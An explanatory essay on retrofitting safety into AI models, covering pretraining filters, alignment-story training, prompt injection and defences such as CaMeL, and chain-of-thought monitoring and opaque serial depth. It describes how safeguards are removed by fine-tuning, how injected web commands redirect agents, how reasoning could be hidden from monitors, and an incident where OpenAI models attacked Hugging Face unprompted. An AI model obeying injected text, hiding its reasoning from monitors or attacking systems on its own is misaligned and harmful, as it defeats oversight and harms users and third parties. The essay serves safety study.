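In nuclear power, safety measures were added to a reactor design that nobody managed to replace. Most power reactors today are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Serious alternatives in the 1950s used gas and graphite, heavy water (a rarer form of water) or liquid sodium. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines. By the end of 1960, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more, and Westinghouse and General Electric had completed or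 begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. When the civilian market took off, light water had a head start that its rivals never overcame.

Electricity companies then ordered many large reactors before anyone had experience of running plants that size. According to an earlier history of the industry that Cowan cites, in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926.

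In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American regulators made the owners of existing plants improve their instruments, control rooms, training and emergency plans, and later light-water designs gained more backup safety systems. Nuclear Engineering International argues that such responses to accidents have probably added to the industry's cost overruns and delays, though their share is hard to separate from that of poor construction management and other problems.

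Yet the accidents did not lead governments or electricity companies to push for other types of reactor. Nuclear Engineering International said that a serious loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power altogether. One reason is that regulators wrote their rules while light water was becoming dominant, and other reactors fit those rules badly in countries that follow the detailed American approach. The first buyer of a new type also pays for lessons that make later plants cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first nuclear plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing the second reduced it by another 4%.

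The light-water case is good evidence that a head start can shut out alternatives, but weak evidence that it shut out a safer one. Cowan describes light water as a technology that experts considered inferior, but defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefits if it had won, which is a broader standard than safety. Nuclear Engineering International lists light water's weaknesses as inefficient use of fuel and poor handling of waste. The alternatives had accidents too. In 1957 a gas-cooled graphite reactor for making plutonium caught fire at Windscale in England, and in 1966 fuel melted in a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Light water also didn't look like a bad choice at the time. In cost estimates from 1954, one kind of light-water reactor was the cheapest of the designs compared, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour against 1.03 for the most expensive,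 though the analyst who summarised the estimates thought that even this difference might be within the margin of error.

It also suggests why the tanker and Android retrofits succeeded. A shipowner could order a double-hull ship from an existing yard and send it to the same ports, and a programmer could use Rust alongside C++. In both cases the safer version worked with most of what was already in place. A new type of reactor, by contrast, needs its own fuel, trained staff and route through licensing. The law also helped the tanker retrofit by imposing the extra cost on all competitors in the same trade.

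### A component map for AI

One rough way to compare AI retrofits is to count how many functions a component affects, which Murmann and Frenken call its pleiotropy. The illustrative map below includes only large effects, and another analyst could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

| Component | Completing tasks | Speed and cost | Working with existing programs | Resisting injected instructions | Withholding dangerous help | Pleiotropy |
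|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| Tool permissions | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | 2 |
| Attention design | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Message format | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | 3 |
| Pretraining corpus | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The message format is listed as affecting tasks because strictly separating instructions from data would also interfere when a user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. Post-training influences how long a model reasons before it answers, and therefore its speed and cost. It also affects existing programs because their owners have built them around the model's behavior. A clumsy output filter would also block harmless answers, which would raise the filter's count to two.

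By this count, post-training should be the hardest component to change, yet developers change it constantly. The explanation is that pleiotropy captures only part of the cost, mainly the re-testing. If each affected function has an even chance of getting no worse, as in the earlier toy calculation, a developer needs $2^k$ attempts on average to change a component with pleiotropy $k$ without losing anything. If one attempt costs $a$, the expected cost is

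$$2^k a.$$

If an attempt at post-training costs $1 million and a pretraining run costs $300 million, the 32 attempts at post-training cost $32 million and the eight attempts at a new corpus cost $2.4 billion. Developers can reduce the second figure by testing new corpora on small models first, if the results carry over to large ones. Even so, a company can afford to keep adjusting a component that affects almost everything only when each attempt is cheap.

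Neither figure includes coordination, which is the main difficulty with message formats. Taking all four cost terms together gives a different order, from the easiest retrofit to the hardest:

| Rank | Component | Main cost | What the retrofit can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output filter | Testing for missed harms and false alarms | Models already in service |
| 2 | Tool permissions | Less useful agents; each product's owner must act | Products already in service |
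| 3 | Post-training | Re-testing nearly everything | Models already in service, through an update |
| 4 | Attention design | New kernels and a great deal of further training | Usually the next model |
| 5 | Pretraining corpus | Another pretraining run | The next base model |
| 6 | Message format | Agreement among developers and changes to outside programs | Only the programs that adopt it |

The last two places in the ranking are debatable. A single company can replace its corpus whenever it is willing to pay, and the extra cost may be small if it was already going to pretrain a new base model. It cannot update everybody else's software, however much it spends, although a popular company could offer a new format and keep supporting the old one for some years. The ranking also covers only difficulty, not usefulness. For example, an output filter is easy to add but leaves any dangerous knowledge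 in the model.

### How quickly AI replaces its installed base

When a developer runs a model as a service, $C_{\text{base}}$ is close to zero because the company can move all its customers to a corrected version without recalling anything. But successive versions may share an old flaw. If Kimi K3's pretraining corpus contained something dangerous, moving customers to K3.1 Pro did not replace that corpus.

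Chips last longer than models, but the stock of them is surprisingly young. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily by a factor of $g$ a year, the total ever sold grows by the same factor, so the share less than a year old is

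$$1 - \frac{1}{g} = 1 - \frac{1}{2.5} = 60\%.$$

Growth has not been perfectly steady, but a direct figure for the total gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means about 62% of it is less than a year old. These shares measure computing power, and because new chips are more powerful than old ones, they make up a smaller share of the number of chips.

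New chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters. Chips sold within the past year make up about half of the capacity in operation if the delay is one quarter, and 37% if it is two.

Even so, this is much faster than the change in tankers. If every AI chip sold from today had a new safety feature, then after two years chips without it would make up only $1/2.5^2$, or 16%, of all capacity sold to date, without anyone modifying an old chip. If designing the feature into a chip took another two years, reaching that share would take four years from the decision. Over the four years from 1990, the share of tankers with double hulls rose by six percentage points.

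For hardware, changing the next generation is far more promising than altering existing units, but this depends on how fast capacity keeps growing. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, only a third of capacity would be less than a year old. Epoch AI has found some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

A stock made up mostly of new chips can still be inflexible. If this year's chips suit the same designs as last year's, the industry has invested much more in those designs. The 16% that are old chips would be the same machines that make up the whole stock today, and they could still train or run everything they can now. This matters little for a safety feature that works by reducing the average amount of harm, but a great deal for one meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret, because those people could use old chips.

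Safety retrofits are least practical for models whose weights have been published. The Android strategy worked because the old code got safer as people fixed it, but the owner of a downloaded model can ignore every update, while attackers may keep finding new ways to misuse it. A better successor protects the people who switch to it, but someone who wants the old model's help with a cyberattack has no reason to switch. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, was six to seven months behind closed models. If that gap persists, a company that discovers a dangerous cyber ability in its own model can correct the model for all its customers, but has perhaps half a year before similar abilities appear in weights that nobody can recall. The last good time to add a safeguard to those weights is before publication, and the safeguard has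 to survive further training by people who want to remove it.

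## Adding safety to AI models during and after training

Adding safeguards in post-training takes little compute, and so does removing them through further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can consistently undo existing protections for downloadable models within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a small dataset, and each step adjusts the weights once. It can also weaken safeguards by accident. After a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own harmless documents, the chatbot may refuse fewer dangerous requests.

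One response is to add safety during pretraining instead of afterward. Because pretraining is so expensive to repeat, developers would want to know how early they have to start and how much it helps.

### How early to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety interventions began and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. They pretrained small models, with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens. They made their safety material from harmful web pages. Another model rewrote some pages to keep the facts but explain why the behaviour was dangerous. The worst pages were turned into conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and is refused. In one series of experiments, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model learned to predict the tag when a passage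 was becoming dangerous.

Some models trained on this material from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then received this material. A last group trained only on safe text throughout, as if developers had filtered out everything harmful.

Sam and colleagues mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. They measured it right after pretraining, then after ordinary post-training (which included some practice in refusing), and then after fine-tuning on grade-school math problems. They also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make each one comply.

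They generated the answers in two ways. The ordinary way picks each token at random from the ten likeliest. The other, SafeBeam, develops ten candidate answers in parallel and drops the half in which the warning tag seems most likely to come next. The best time to start depended on which one they used:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
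| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on math | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe right after pretraining. This makes sense because a model trained without any harmful requests has had no chance to learn what to refuse.

It is harder to say why starting at 0% was not always best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on safety material before it has a good grasp of language may learn only shallow rules, whereas one that already understands the subject can connect the material to what it knows. This explanation remains a guess. SafeBeam, however, would benefit from the longest possible exposure, because it relies on accurate predictions of the tag, which improve with practice. One result supports this: the earlier the safety material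 began, the more easily a simple classifier using only the model's internal numbers could separate safe from harmful text, especially when the material included tags.

An early start did not make the models less capable. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% for the one that started at 20%, 35.6% for the one that started at 60%, and 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text. The largest difference was on trivia questions, where the model that started at 0% got 12.7% right and the model trained only on safe text got 6.0%. With ordinary generation, models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

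These are small models, and the error bars come from repeatedly sampling answers, not from repeating pretraining, so some of the differences between starting points could be chance. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount cannot fully explain the differences.

The most important limitation for retrofits is that the corpus was already sorted, so even the models that started safety training at 60% had not been trained on anything harmful before then. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that safety training has to begin with the first token, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model on the unsorted web for months before addressing safety.

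### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

A second experiment did begin with ordinary web text, which includes many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate the AI behavior described in its training text. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

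They then gave the models thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served aims the AI's developers did not intend. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The questions drawn from textbooks are the fairer test because they had no matching documents.

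| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The 45% for ordinary web text is weak evidence that the web makes models misaligned, because a model that picked at random would score 50%. The drop to 6% on textbook questions is much more convincing, because the model had to apply what it had learned to new situations. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones.

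The difference survived post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on stories of misaligned AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training, which fits the poor results from safe-only text in the timing experiment.

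The developer of an existing model will be most interested in what happened when the stories came late. In a separate comparison after post-training, models that had read them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. When Tice and colleagues instead took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them stories, the figure was 15.2%. A full pretraining run cost them about 20,000 hours of GPU time. If the cost is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, the late addition took about

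$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{550} \approx 36 \text{ hours.}$$

The late version also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% with stories throughout pretraining, and to 47% with stories added late. With only one run of each kind, the two-point difference may not mean much. Still, this safety retrofit came close to the built-in version with a tiny fraction of the resources.

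It is uncertain how much these stories would help a leading model. Tice and colleagues tested models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from working for hours with real tools. A model could learn that stories about AI assistants end well without behaving any better as an agent. Their post-training was also much simpler than what leading companies do, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning, and most of its safety examples were about misuse by people rather than AI seeking power. The stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

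### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Dangerous knowledge is a different problem from bad behaviour, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They tested the models on a public set of questions about related but harmless facts, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. The first searched for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the corpus. A small classifier then classified the rest. Together the two stages used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers left out the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged.

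They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers. These models showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it was meant to remove. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the post-training methods could withstand. The best of those methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Before any tampering, it protected about as well as the filter, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topic.

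This is strong evidence for building in at least one kind of safety. Filtering could still fail against a determined attacker, though, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips and a well-funded group could continue for much longer. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search engine might find what its developers had left out. Circuit breaking did help when the passage was supplied, and combining the two methods gave the best overall protection, but no model resisted an attacker who supplied the passage and also fine-tuned the model.

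The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could serve the same model to everyone but give only trusted biologists access to a database of sensitive material.

Filtering did well in this experiment but relatively badly in the previous two, probably because its effectiveness depends on whether developers want the model to lack a fact or a tendency.

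A model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but it doesn't need knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

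This was not a fair test of filtering a pretraining corpus. Because Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by post-training K3, the cuts probably affected only the later training and left what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve and which a list of suspicious words could not remove without making the model worse at coding.

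The cuts may still have achieved Moonshot's aim of not extending what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The released version did not beat that score, though the uncut one would have.

### Prompt injection, a flaw that training has not removed

Prompt injection comes from the choice to put instructions and data in a single stream, which is harder to revisit than the contents of a training corpus. Post-training teaches the model to obey text in some positions and not in others, but this is only a learned habit, so it can fail. A command hidden in a web page resembles the commands the model has learned to follow, and a model asked to summarise the page can't simply ignore it.

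David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into an ordinary form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. That remedy does not work for a language model, which has no separate channels for instructions and data.

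In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over anything from a tool or web page. Like the rotation that Zverev and colleagues applied to data, this made attacks succeed less often but didn't stop them all.

Published success rates can also be too optimistic when defences are tested only against old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, as a real attacker would. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

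Even a low rate can be too high for an agent that reads a lot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model, when it was using a web browser, succeeded about 1% of the time, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. Suppose that each malicious page has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that comes across 100 of them will obey at least one with probability

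$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Another approach is to assume that attacks will sometimes fool the model and to limit what happens next. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with CaMeL, a system they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Imagine that a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request in steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the meeting notes, find Bob's address and the name of the document, and send it.
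2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no access to any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends anything, it checks a rule, such as whether this recipient may see this document.

If the notes contain a hidden command to delete the user's files, the second model may well be fooled, but it cannot delete anything, and the program contains no step that deletes files. If the hidden text instead makes the model extract an attacker's address, the rule can still block the email. The protection does not depend on either model's judgement about which text to trust.

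Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents. With its security guarantees in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It is poorly suited to some tasks, such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the first model has to plan before the data is read, and here the plan depends on the list. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the software asks for permission too often, the user will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. CaMeL also can't prevent a malicious document from producing a false summary, since that requires no forbidden action.

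CaMeL's great advantage for hardening is that it leaves the model and the message format unchanged, so the owner of one product can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. The original flaw stays in every model, much as Android's old code stayed in the phone, but the system around the model reduces the harm the flaw does.

Nobody responsible for these systems seems to expect a complete fix soon. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams on the web and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C recommends designing products so that a successful attack can do little damage, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Retrofitting is therefore impractical at present if the requirement is "no successful attacks", but quite feasible for a requirement like "no untrusted document may cause a payment", if users accept a somewhat less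 capable agent.

### Values inside the model or controls outside it

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron et al., 2025) makes the most ambitious case for building safety into training. It argues that developers create abilities first and add values later because of a historical accident. Early models were so weak that making them more capable was the only pressing task, and by the time safety mattered, the training procedure was already in place. The paper calls post-training "putting lipstick on a pig", on the grounds that the model has already formed its patterns of reasoning and the added values are easy to remove.

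One proposal is to have existing models rewrite the whole training corpus so that a new model learns values and knowledge together. The new model would read the experiences of a single first-person narrator who studies books, talks with teachers and relatives, and reflects on what it has learned, rather than disconnected texts by millions of authors. The material would progress from simple to difficult, as in a child's education, and would reflect the chosen values from the first token. If this worked, an attacker would find it difficult to remove the values without also damaging the model's skills.

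The best evidence for this view comes from the filtering experiment, in which ignorance created by filtering the pretraining data survived fine-tuning attacks that quickly undid a good post-training method. The evidence for starting at the first token of pretraining is much weaker. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and in the two studies of timing, a later start was sometimes better and sometimes almost as good.

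Aydin and colleagues also acknowledge that developers would have to decide on the values at the outset, and that customers may prefer a neutral model they can adapt to many purposes. They reply that a product is not worth much if a clever prompt can make it act against its owner.

A more serious problem is that values that are hard for an attacker to remove are also hard for the developer to correct. If the rewritten corpus taught something harmful, perhaps because the models that rewrote it were flawed, the developer might have to pretrain the model again.

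Aydin and colleagues support their case with the history of nuclear power, where the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to a great deal of research on reactors that are safe by design. Light-water reactors nevertheless remained dominant, so the example also illustrates how hard it is to act on such research once a design is entrenched.

The opposite view is that a safeguard should work whatever the model's values are. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues this for robots that run on large AI models. However well such a model behaves on average, it will sometimes meet a situation unlike anything in its training, and if it then makes a mistake, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. The paper calls for separate components that check the robot's plans and movements and can block them. The model cannot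 bypass these components, and engineers can test them without understanding the model and update them when the requirements change.

Kim and colleagues do not think any single external check is enough. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, while a language model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose several specialised checks. They also accept that training improves a model's typical behaviour.

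External checks work best where someone can state exactly what must not happen. For example, a check can keep a robot's joints within known limits or block payments to unapproved accounts. It is much harder to define what makes a statement harmful. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, notes that mathematical verification often cannot handle properties that are this hard to define, and that software monitoring a running system may have no correct answer to compare the system's output with. The report also calls for safety to be a main objective in the design of learning algorithms and architectures, and says industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from.

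The better approach depends a lot on who runs the model. A company that offers a model as a service controls the checks around it, so it has less need for values that nobody can remove. When a model's weights are published, only protections the developer built into the model have a chance of lasting. So far, the evidence that they last is better for leaving knowledge out of the model than for giving it good values.

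### How much of today's safety comes from safeguards

If leading models cause little serious harm today, the reason may be that existing safeguards are working, or that the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if the safeguards fail.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. But if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. These safeguards include automated monitoring, isolated environments for running models, and reviews of the code that models write.

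In October, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence in Anthropic's report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

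The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. An outside evaluator who depends on the company for information would have more reason to be too gentle than too harsh, which makes the criticism more credible.

The protection that limited capability provides is also temporary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more internal data, examined the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As models improve, safety will depend more on monitoring, access controls and training.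 Developers can strengthen monitoring and access controls within weeks, but a safeguard that has to be in the pretraining corpus must be ready before they start training the model.

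## Readable reasoning as a design choice still open

An AI agent is much easier to monitor if it writes down its thinking. On hard tasks, most leading models write a chain of thought, in which they plan, try things out and correct mistakes before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag anything suspicious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that misbehaving models often say what they are doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second phrase shows that a prompt injection has worked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

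In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*) that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running at the time. The company has said the system would probably have caught the attack (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

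A developer can retrofit a monitor like this within weeks, but the monitor needs something to read, and that depends on the model's architecture and training. Monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions, is therefore partly a built-in safety property. Researchers already know how to build models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down, but developers have not yet decided whether to use them.

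### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer is a stack of layers. To produce a token, it passes numbers up through the stack, and each layer processes the output of the layer below. Attention also lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward to later tokens. It can return from a higher layer to a lower one only through a written token, which the model reads in at the bottom of the stack when it starts on the next token.

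Suppose a problem has 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps before it has to write something. It therefore needs at least nine passes through its layers to solve the problem, and it must write down intermediate results at least eight times.

This is why Korbak and colleagues say that thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks. On easier tasks, a model may still think out loud out of habit from training, but this is less reliable. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. In practice, models mostly use words as people do because they learned to write from human text in pretraining. Readable reasoning thus depends on both the architecture and pretraining on human text, and a developer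 could lose it by changing either.

Even for hard tasks, the protection is incomplete. A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its internal numbers. Some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

Writing everything down is also inefficient. A token from a dictionary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits of information. If the model's internal state at the top of the stack consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds up to 32,768 bits, and nearly all of this is unavailable to the lower layers on the next pass. Designers have found several ways around the bottleneck:

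- A looped transformer sends its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token.
- A recurrent network keeps an internal state and passes it from each token to the next.
- A model with continuous latent reasoning feeds the final internal state straight back in at the bottom, in place of a token. It can do this many times before it writes anything.

AI researchers call the unwritten reasoning "neuralese". It appeals to companies because it could lower their costs. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power, though it is unclear whether the largest models would see similar savings.

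### Opaque serial depth

These designs differ a lot in how much reasoning can stay hidden in them, so a way to measure this would help. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret, such as a written token.

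To define length, they treat the model as a circuit of very simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain counts. The same function can have many circuits, and the depth of a function $f$ is that of the shallowest one of reasonable size:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C} \; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P).$$

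Opaque serial depth is the largest such value between one set of interpretable points and the next. Nobody can search all possible circuits, but any working circuit gives an upper limit.

A toy model with three layers of four neurons each, without attention, takes 12 steps to run, or four per layer. Each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step, since the multiplications happen together), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies a simple function (one step).

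A standard model writes a token after every pass, so its opaque depth stays at 12 however long it reasons. If it runs the stack twice before each token, the depth is 24. In a recurrent version, each neuron also receives the four numbers that its layer calculated for the previous token. Adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four, so each layer takes five steps instead of four. Over ten tokens, the longest path goes up three layers and along ten tokens, which is $3 + 10 - 1 = 12$ layer calculations, or 60 steps. With latent reasoning, ten passes through the stack form a single chain of 120 steps.

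| Design | Opaque depth after 10 reasoning steps | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 12 |
| Looped twice | 24 | 24 |
| Recurrent | 60 | 510 |
| Latent reasoning | 120 | 1,200 |

The recurrent model may write as much text as the standard one, but its depth still grows because it also passes information through a second route that nobody can read.

The numbers are larger for real models but follow the same pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models from Google, which has about 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. Using one automatic method for both, they also found a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for a Gemma model of similar active size. This is only one example, but it suggests that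 the industry's move to mixture-of-experts models, made to save computation, may have helped keep reasoning readable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out more precise rules for which steps count as interpretable. The step must output text, in a vocabulary whose meanings the model learned in pretraining, and developers must not have modified the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. With these rules, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, an internal state of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens:

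$$\text{depth} \approx L \left( 4 \lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17 \right).$$

A model with 60 layers, an internal state 4,096 numbers wide and a text of 131,072 tokens has a hidden depth of $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$. Doubling the width raises the depth by only 5%. Running the whole stack of layers twice doubles it to 9,840, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to 4.9 million. By Redwood Research's count, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. So companies have made models far more capable without adding much hidden depth, and latent reasoning would be an abrupt change.

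The measure requires only the plans for a model, which is a big practical advantage for anyone worried about design choices becoming entrenched. A company can calculate it before paying for a training run, when it doesn't yet have a trained model to defend.

It can also show side effects of changes made for other reasons. Kimi K3, which uses linear attention to save computation, has a noticeably higher depth per layer than standard transformers, and Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in its own definition of depth, which counts some long chains of trivial calculations.

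Depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a model has room for, not how well the model uses that room. It also doesn't reflect most of what happens in post-training. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, Redwood Research would still count it as text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a different objection from Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. Specialists in circuit complexity have told Irving that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds would be "a fake bound". If they are right, depth is useful for comparing designs, but no particular value would prove that a model is safe.

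### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in its next model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

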